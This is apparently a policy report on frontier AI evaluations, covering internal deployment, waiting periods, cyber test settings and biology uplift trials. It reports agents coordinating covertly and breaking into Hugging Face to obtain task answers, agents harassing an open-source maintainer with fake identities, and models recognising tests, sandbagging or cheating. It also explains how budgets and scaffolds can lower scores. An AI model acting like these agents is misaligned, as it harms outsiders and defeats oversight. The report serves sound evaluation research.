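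At a minimum, METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Even that is too late to address the risk of theft, because a model's weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist. METR therefore also wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and not to train models they can't secure. It still considers testing before release necessary.

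A rule that requires testing before release could make internal use more attractive. A developer that expects a bad result can postpone the release and keep using the model for its own research, and it loses less by waiting if the model is very useful inside the company. This would be displaced latitude, but to detect it, outsiders would have to know whether the time between first internal use and release grew after the rule took effect, and developers seldom publish the date of first internal use. The evidence so far looks more like remaining latitude, since companies used new models internally before anyone proposed such a rule.

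Companies can also leave internal models less protected than public ones. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who wrote a paper with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, said that in many cases companies had not deployed internal safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI has found, and attributes it mainly to "a highly capable, internal-only research model". That model ran 95% of the agents, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately,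 had been cooperating through a message board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack to try to get the answers to the task OpenAI had set them.

The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August and the outside investigation published with it, as reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Jackson, Ford and Constantin, 2026).

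| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An automated alert led another team to the message board, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | The message board broke down, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| About 18 July | OpenAI worked out what had happened |

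The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, writes that OpenAI's employees did not know about the attack for several days. This is consistent with the earlier warnings if staff had seen parts of the behaviour for six weeks without realising how serious it was. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

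OpenAI first treated the attack as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses difficult tasks that the agents had no safe way to exit.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was a small outside investigation by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had six days to review well over a thousand long transcripts, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's model Sol, which had taken part in the activity. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the account of the first warning in May depends on what OpenAI told them. They had no access to the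 internal model and could not measure how far ahead it was of the models OpenAI sold.

### Would earlier tests have helped?

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. This is plainly right for the internal model. OpenAI had not released it and has since shut it down, so a test required before release would never have taken place.

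It is less clear that an earlier capability test would have changed much. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already given good reason to think frontier models could carry out such an attack. OpenAI had failed to anticipate that its agents would do so without being asked, which a high score on a cyber benchmark does little to predict.

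The agents were also taking a test when they attacked. Moving the same test to an earlier date could have brought the attack forward. Better isolation might have prevented it, as might a decision in May or June to stop the run. OpenAI's staff had enough information to stop the run on 27 June, and no outsider could overrule them. Apollo's broader argument, that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, fits this case better. Its examples are whether a company's monitors cover all its uses of a model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Apollo wants outside assessors with the same access as employees, which GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends.

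Constantin reports that European incident-reporting requirements may not cover this model, presumably because OpenAI never put it on the market.

UK AISI's guidance now also treats development as a time when things go wrong. In October 2026, the institute published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

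### Waiting periods

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for developers to improve their models more slowly, so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait considerably.

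Amodei is mainly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which then build even better ones. He regards this as a spectrum. At one end are mundane jobs that companies have long given models, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other, models would build their successors without human involvement or understanding, which he thinks would be dangerous. The waiting period is meant to separate the two.

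Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff could still give the model other work from the first day, and the end of the wait doesn't depend on any test result. Going by the Frontier Model Forum's figures, two weeks would be long enough for automated benchmarks and most bottleneck assessments, but not for a study with human volunteers.

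Lifland (2026) estimates how much such waits would slow AI progress in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. In the group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Waits of 14 days, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

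These figures are medians of very wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait also rests on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The effect would be smaller if developers could exempt small improvements.

Waiting to use a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research *m* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays progress by about *w*(1 − 1/*m*) days, provided the next model is at least *w* days away. For a model that makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait causes a delay of just under 5 days, which adds up to 28 days over six generations of models. The delay from a given wait is small when models contribute little to research and grows as they contribute more.

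In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates 84 days for the same six generations by assuming that research makes no progress during the waits. He considers even this far too little, and objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. Häggström argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

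### What a waiting rule leaves open

Anthropic's commitment starts the waiting period when training ends. A checkpoint saved a month earlier may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Read literally, the commitment would let researchers use that checkpoint while training continued, although Anthropic may not intend this. If the waiting period started at an early checkpoint instead, it could end before the stronger final version exists.

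annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, would give every checkpoint its own clock. It would start when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the weights with an auditor. Until it ran out, after 10 days at first and possibly 90 later, the company could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. This is much stricter than Anthropic's commitment, which restricts only capability research. The company could keep training the model in the meantime. If the wait blocked training too, annawang expects that developers would pull out fewer checkpoints for testing.

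Under this proposal, a lot depends on what counts as safety testing. Developers use many of the same evaluations to find dangers and to decide how to train the next model, so a company could describe much of its research as testing. The exemption would also have allowed at least some runs like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, depending on how OpenAI classified them. To address this, a rule could require developers to say beforehand what a test is for and what would make them stop it.

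The definition of a new model matters just as much. Amodei's proposal applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody must decide what is significant. Suppose a rule requires a wait whenever a model gains 10 points on some index of capability, and a company improves its model by 6 points at a time. The company never has to wait if the rule compares each version with the one before. annawang proposes comparing each version with the last one that completed a wait, in which case the second improvement brings the gain to 12 points and triggers a wait.

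This closes the gap between small updates, but someone still has to measure the gain. If the developer measures it, the developer can again choose the scaffold or the number of attempts. The proposal would penalise a company that wrongly claimed a model was not covered, but this helps only if someone else discovers the error.

### The case against full tests on unfinished models

Full tests take a lot of specialist time, and the results go out of date as training continues. If a company saved an important checkpoint every two weeks and gave each one a two-week bottleneck assessment, its specialists would have no time for other work, and many of the models they tested would never be used.

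Unfinished models are also hard to test. A checkpoint that has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools properly may fail a task that the finished model will do easily. A high score at this stage is a useful warning, but a low score is weak evidence of safety, and a company might be tempted to treat it as clearance.

A company that waits to use its best model may fall behind competitors that don't wait, and it loses whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. annawang allows one exception, when a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it. The auditor could then release that checkpoint early, for that incident only.

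Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) addresses part of this problem by proposing that outsiders examine earlier checkpoints during training, which wouldn't delay the release. Apollo adds that testing an unfinished model may reveal things that testing the finished one wouldn't. For example, a model might openly reason about deceiving its developers halfway through training and later learn to hide this. Apollo is very uncertain whether this will happen, and it has an interest in recommending these assessments because it intends to carry them out itself. In the least demanding version, developers would only have to run a fixed set of Apollo's tests on their own checkpoints and send back the results.

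Developers could also use cheap tests to decide when expensive ones are worthwhile. UK AISI earlier suggested testing a model again if, during training, it overtakes the previous best on general capability benchmarks. A developer could run these benchmarks at regular intervals and bring in its specialists only when the scores rise sharply. This would have been little use against the Hugging Face attack, but it would catch many models that develop dangerous capabilities months before release.

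### How long testers get

Testing before release seems to have become shorter between 2024 and 2025, at least at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company was giving some testers days for work that had previously taken months. Across the industry, outside testers have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days. OpenAI could fairly say that it had automated more of its tests, so a day of testing covered more in 2025 than in 2023.

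The evidence that testing became longer in 2026 is weaker. The American reviews give officials some time with a model before release, and Astra's delays may have given OpenAI's own testers more time. But the company also had to put safeguards in place for Astra, so we can't tell from the delays how many extra days its testers had.

Testers may also need more time than they used to. annawang points out that some problems appear only when models work for long periods, remember earlier work or operate in large groups. Five consecutive runs as long as Astra's 29-hour browser attack would take about six days, almost all of the week METR had with GPT-4.5.

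## Cyber tests and the choice of tools, scaffold and computing budget

Testers who have enough time must still decide which tools, scaffold and computing budget to give a model. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to match a realistic adversary's effort doesn't settle this, because adversaries range from a teenager with a chatbot subscription to a foreign intelligence service. The choice matters a lot in cyber tests, where a model may work as an agent for hours. UK AISI uses two main kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. In a cyber range, it attacks a simulated network over many steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

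The tester sets the computing budget, the scaffold, the tools, the number of attempts and how readily the model refuses. Developers controlled all of these settings before anybody proposed a fixed method, and there is no public evidence that a rule has changed how they use them. But researchers have measured how much some of the settings can change a score.

### Computing budgets

Testers usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use in one attempt. An agent that reaches the cap fails the task, even if it was close to a solution.

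UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the token budget has a large effect on performance in narrow cyber tasks. The institute estimated how long a task could be, in human working time, before a model's success rate fell below 80%. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the hardest ones first. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

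*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by UK AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, UK AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would score 17.5% with a cap of 10 million tokens and 23% with a cap of 20 million. If safeguards were required at 20%, a developer could use the prescribed tasks and prompts and still stay below the threshold by choosing the lower cap.

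A low cap doesn't by itself show evasion. UK AISI used the 2.5 million cap and a simple scaffold in its own earlier tests, and acknowledged that both understate what models can do. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate the length of task they could handle. The cap also kept results comparable between models. A standard meant to rank models may therefore need different settings from one meant to find the most a model can do.

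Even a ranking of models can mislead at a low token budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. UK AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that compares its new model with an older one at a low budget may therefore measure a smaller improvement than an attacker with a larger one would see.

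Larger token budgets raise scores on some tests but not others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets far above the usual ones. Scores kept rising on hard mathematics and on tasks carried out in a computer terminal. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. A single budget for every kind of danger test would probably be wastefully high for some and too low for others.

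Cost is a weak reason for a low cap on any one attempt. In the study with Irregular, the average run at UK AISI's 50 million limit cost about $10, and every run cost less than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which a large developer can easily afford.

A standard would also have to specify whether it caps tokens or money. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, quotes UK AISI's prices for a cyber-range run of 100 million tokens: roughly $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and an estimated $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. A token cap would not account for these extra attempts, which matter a lot if V4-Pro succeeds occasionally but little if it can't do the task at all.

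### Scaffolds and tools

The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed, and the comparisons below come from non-cyber tasks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the evaluator's own scaffolds with those two commercial ones on software tasks. METR's simpler scaffold, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. Its other scaffold, Triframe, has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out. Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into Claude Code and Codex, which they tuned to their own models.

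METR found no significant benefit from either Claude Code or Codex. When it resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Part of the reason may be that both products are designed for a person to check in occasionally. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

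Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences on a benchmark of general office-style tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, while the difference for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold, but among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on these questions.

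The 28-point difference excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures halves the difference to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the scaffold altered a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. If a model needs 1 million tokens to solve a task in one scaffold and 40 million in another, it passes under a 10 million token cap only in the first, although it would pass in both with a large enough budget. A developer could therefore comply with a rule on budgets and still get a low score by choosing a wasteful scaffold.

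Clean measurements of what a single tool contributes in a cyber test are harder to find. A debugger clearly helps on a task like those in ExploitBench, because it shows what is in a program's memory when the program crashes, which an agent without one has to infer. A test that withholds ordinary tools partly measures how well the model copes without them, and few attackers would choose to work that way.

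### How many attempts

If a model solves a task in 10% of independent attempts, it will fail ten attempts in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it will succeed at least once in about 65% of sets of ten. A developer could truthfully report either 10% or 65%.

| Chance of success in one attempt | At least one success in 5 | In 10 | In 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
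| 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |

The calculation applies to one task at a time. If a model scores 10% on a set of ten tasks because it always solves one and never solves the other nine, further attempts won't raise its score. Testers should therefore publish results for each task, since the average would be the same for a model with a 10% chance on every task.

How results are reported can change how models compare on UK AISI's cyber range, The Last Ones. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, while the earlier checkpoint and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed it in three. A rule based on whether a model can complete the range at all would treat all three alike, whereas a rule based on success rate would rate the newer checkpoint twice as high. Ten attempts are too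 few to be sure that the newer checkpoint is better. If both Mythos checkpoints had a true success rate of about 45%, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time.

Which figure is more useful depends on the attack. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a browser on his own computer can fail as often as he likes and needs only one success, but an attacker on a company's live network may set off an alarm at the first mistake.

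Many short attempts are also a poor substitute for one long attempt on some tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed computing budget across several separate attempts worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and worst on tasks where the model acts in an environment that keeps its state, as a computer does. A standard that required ten attempts but let the developer split a small budget between them could therefore make a cyber test weaker.

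### Versions with refusals removed

Cyber testers usually want a model that doesn't refuse, for the same reasons that helpful-only versions are useful in other dangerous capability tests. A model's training can make it decline a task, or a separate filter called a classifier can block the exchange. If testers remove only one of these barriers, a capable model may still score low.

In December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had solved its hardest cyber range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. UK AISI notes that the results don't reflect what the models do with safeguards on, as the public uses them. Measuring how much the safeguards lower the score would take a second set of runs with them active. Safeguards can lower a score considerably, as they did when Astra refused many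 of OpenAI's questions on tacit laboratory knowledge.

A single released model can have several refusal settings. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more for users flagged as potentially high risk. A rule that required tests of "the released model" would have to specify which setting to test.

### Internet access after the summer of 2026

UK AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests because attackers have it and agents needed it to download tools. In late July 2026, some agents used that access against real people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond their task and took 19 actions against outside people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

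In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases this had depended on people's vigilance.

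UK AISI had deliberately connected these agents to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the agents had not escaped from anything. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended limits. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

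UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing, with tighter controls on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which had been the default in the institute's cyber ranges.

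Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had already disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic announced the suspension in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), which also reported more unintended actions on real websites.

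These restrictions protect people who never agreed to take part in a test, and it would be hard to justify lifting them just to get a more accurate score. But an agent may do worse under them than it would in a real attack. Without the internet, it can't look up documentation for an unfamiliar program or download an exploit published last week. It is unclear how much this lowers scores.

Testers can recover some of the loss by putting copies of common tools and documentation inside the closed network. They could also estimate the loss roughly by running an older, less dangerous model with and without the restrictions, though the estimate might be too low for a newer model that makes better use of the internet. In one respect, a closed network makes the test more accurate, because an agent can't look for the answers online, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

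The incidents also give developers a respectable reason to choose a weaker test. A company that cuts internet access may be protecting outsiders, trying to lower its model's score, or both, and the result would look the same in each case. A standard could address this by providing a shared closed environment with the same tools for every model, instead of letting each company decide what to remove.

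### Specifying settings that don't go stale

The simplest rule would be a minimum budget, say 50 million tokens per attempt, but it would soon be out of date as models learn to use more. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which depend on checking whether a model still reaches harder tasks when it gets more computing. A standard could require developers to keep doubling the budget until a doubling raises the success rate by less than 2 percentage points. The developer of the model in the earlier example, which gained 5.4 points per doubling, would have to continue.

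This could get very expensive, so the standard would also need an upper limit. A developer that reached the limit while scores were still rising would have to report its result as a lower bound and choose safeguards accordingly. With a threshold of 20%, a score of 18% that is still rising should count as a warning rather than a pass.

A developer could also stop raising the budget too early. McFadyen and colleagues warn that scores may level off because of time limits or because the scaffold manages the agent's notes poorly. A company with a poor scaffold would then satisfy the doubling rule at a low budget, so a rule about budgets works only together with one about scaffolds.

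One solution is a public reference scaffold. Each developer would test its model in both the reference scaffold and its own, and use the higher score. Developers could still build better scaffolds, but they couldn't lower their scores by using worse ones. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing toolkit, would be a natural basis for the reference scaffold, since AISI reports that METR and other governments' institutes already use it.

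A single reference scaffold would suit some models better than others. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, using an adapter designed for OpenAI's models. The adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, which a general scaffold might not do. The standard could offer two or three reference scaffolds and take the best result. Luck would inflate that result a little, but overstating a capability is the safer error in a danger test.

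Somebody would also have to update the reference, because a better public scaffold can make a model more dangerous even if its weights haven't changed. If a new scaffold raised the scores of a few older models by, say, 5 points, the body in charge could adopt it and require new tests of models that had been within 5 points of a threshold. Models far below the threshold could wait. Without such a trigger, companies would either have to retest after every minor improvement in public software or never have to retest.

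Disclosure is the easiest measure to adopt and doesn't require agreement on the right settings. UK AISI and Irregular want evaluators to state their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, so that readers can tell a weak model from a tightly restricted one. But disclosure only helps if it is accurate, and outsiders often rely on what the developer tells them. METR based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on the company's assertions about how it had elicited the model's abilities and what the model could use.

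Even a developer that follows all these rules can get a misleading score if the model recognises the test. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed environments had worked out the institute's name, reconstructed some of its recent research and inferred who one of the human operators was, even though the institute had taken steps to prevent this. A model that knows it is being tested could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, but a model that recognises a test won't necessarily do this. Cheating can also push scores up, and UK AISI has found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can check for sandbagging by looking at whether a model fails at steps it completes easily elsewhere, but a model that hid the same ability everywhere would pass that check.

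## Biology trials and the choice of human comparison

A cyber test can end with a working attack on a practice machine. Biology has no safe equivalent, because testers can't ask a volunteer to make a dangerous pathogen. They instead use harmless questions and tasks, and compare the results with what people can do. A rule could fix the tasks and the elicitation and still let developers choose which people take part and what help they get.

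Testers can compare a model with people by giving both the same questions, or they can run an uplift trial, in which some people work with the model and others work without it. The results can differ, because a model may beat most experts in a written test but be little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that people increasingly cite uplift trials in decisions about releasing models.

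### Models against experts

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on virology questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. The test's human baseline is 22.1%, the average score of virologists who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and help from colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading reasoning model of the time beat 94% of the experts, even in their own specialities.

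The experts' low average partly reflects the all-or-nothing scoring. If a question has six statements, someone who judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right only 26% of the time (0.8^6). With 90% accuracy per statement, that rises to 53%. A model can therefore double the experts' score with a much smaller lead in accuracy on individual statements.

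The result can also depend on which expert score a developer chooses for comparison. OpenAI used the 80th percentile as its threshold for virology. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model, uses the experts' overall score of 21.1% on a text-only version of the same test. For two other biology tests, the report gives figures slightly above the median expert. Beam scored 52% in virology, above both virology figures, but a model scoring 25% would have exceeded only the 21.1% figure.

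### Three trials of people with and without AI

Three trials published in 2026 compared people using AI with people using only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Active Site, a research organisation, ran in a real laboratory. Zhang and colleagues set participants tasks on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which people wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of Gupta and Mohanty's team worked at Amazon. The table gives only the biological part of their trial.

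| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments | 139 people with at least one college biology course but no completed major or minor |
| Control | Internet, with AI blocked | Internet, with AI forbidden | Internet search |
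| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 1.5 hours for most written questions and 13 hours for the longest task | Six hours, plus four more for those who revised a plan |
| Preparation for using AI | Four hours of training for everyone | Some had already tested models or written prompts for them | Groups roughly balanced by earlier experience of AI |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 from three companies | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | One unreleased model |
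| Outcome | Completed laboratory work | Correct answers, designs and code | Plans graded by experts |
| Main result | 5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high with AI (2.63 to 6.87) | No material uplift |

Hong and colleagues' participants had to work out for themselves how to make a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed all three of these tasks: growing human cells, assembling two DNA molecules and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55%), and the group tended to get further through the steps of each task. After the trial, the researchers added an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at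 a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the three tasks. Since so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Zhang and colleagues describe their participants as 4.16 times "more accurate" with AI, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose roughly 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The gain is still large, and the interval is well above 1.

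*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares these two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' observations fit this. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model. But the trials also differed in their participants, time allowed and task difficulty, so the type of work may not explain the whole difference in results.

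In Gupta and colleagues' trial, the two kinds of comparison gave different results. Experts rated the model's instruction as at least expert-level in 19% of the biological plans that people made with it, above the study's 10% threshold. But these plans were not materially better than the ones people made with internet search. The model may have given expert-level instruction that people could mostly have found online.

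### Who counts as a novice

OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, but "novice" meant quite different people in the three trials. Half of Hong and colleagues' participants studied biology-related subjects. The ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants who answered the written questions had mostly non-scientific backgrounds, including English and film. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program.

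Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no biology training because they probably couldn't act on a model's instructions. They excluded people with more training partly because their existing skills would inflate the measured uplift. That reason is weak for a controlled trial, because both groups would include skilled people. They also give a better reason, which is that safety frameworks mostly cover whether a model enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a serious threat.

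Testing only beginners could also understate the danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than beginners do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed how much AI helped with the cell-growing task, but few of their participants had much experience.

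Using experts as the baseline changes the result even more. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% with only the internet, a 5.4-fold gain. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, so the novices with AI scored only 1.25 times as high as the experts. Both comparisons are informative, but only the 5.4-fold gain is an uplift, because the other figure compares people with different levels of expertise. The novices also had up to an hour and a half per question, at least three times as long as the experts had.

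### What the control group may use

If 60% of novices complete a practice task with a new model, the size of the improvement depends on how many complete it without the model.

| What the control group uses | Control group's success | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 20% | 3.0 | 40 points | 6.0 |
| The internet | 30% | 2.0 | 30 points | 3.5 |
| The internet and an older model | 50% | 1.2 | 10 points | 1.5 |

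If a rule required safeguards once a model made success 1.5 times as likely, the developer would need them when the control group used the internet but not when it used an older model. The same twofold gain in probability over the internet is a 3.5-fold gain in odds, so a threshold of "threefold uplift" would be ambiguous unless it specified the measure.

Safety frameworks already use different controls. Gupta and colleagues compared several frameworks and quote Meta's baseline as "textbooks, internet, existing AI". Their own trial compared the model with internet search.

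In the longest task of Zhang and colleagues' study, the researchers gave every participant the scientific paper on which the task was based. The control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think the paper removed most of the need to search the literature, where AI might have helped. If they are right, a developer could reduce the measured uplift by giving both groups very good reading material. This would be fair if an attacker could easily find the same material, but misleading if finding it was the hard part.

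### The moving control

A trial whose control group has no AI estimates how much AI helps in total. If the control group has an older model instead, the trial estimates how much the new model adds. These comparisons were nearly equivalent when hardly anyone had a capable AI model, but now a person who can't use a new model can usually use last year's. The amount each new model adds can be small even as the total grows.

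Suppose 10% of novices complete a task using the internet, and each new model makes success 1.2 times as likely as it was with the previous model.

| | Success | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | | |
| Model 1 | 12% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Model 2 | 14.4% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Model 3 | 17.3% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Model 4 | 20.7% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Model 5 | 24.9% | 1.2 | 2.5 |

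With a threshold of 1.5, none of these models would need safeguards if developers compared each one only with its predecessor. If they kept the internet as the control, every model from the third onwards would need them.

Small steps are also much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 12%, a trial would need about 3,800 people in each group, compared with about 100 per group for the rise from 10% to 24.9%. A developer that runs a small trial against the previous model will therefore usually find no significant difference, even if steady increases from one model to the next eventually add up to a large one.

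Reflection AI compared Beam with existing models when it released Beam's weights in November 2026. The company rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which means, among other things, that the model does not materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". In its uplift trial, ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A trial this small can reliably detect only very large differences.

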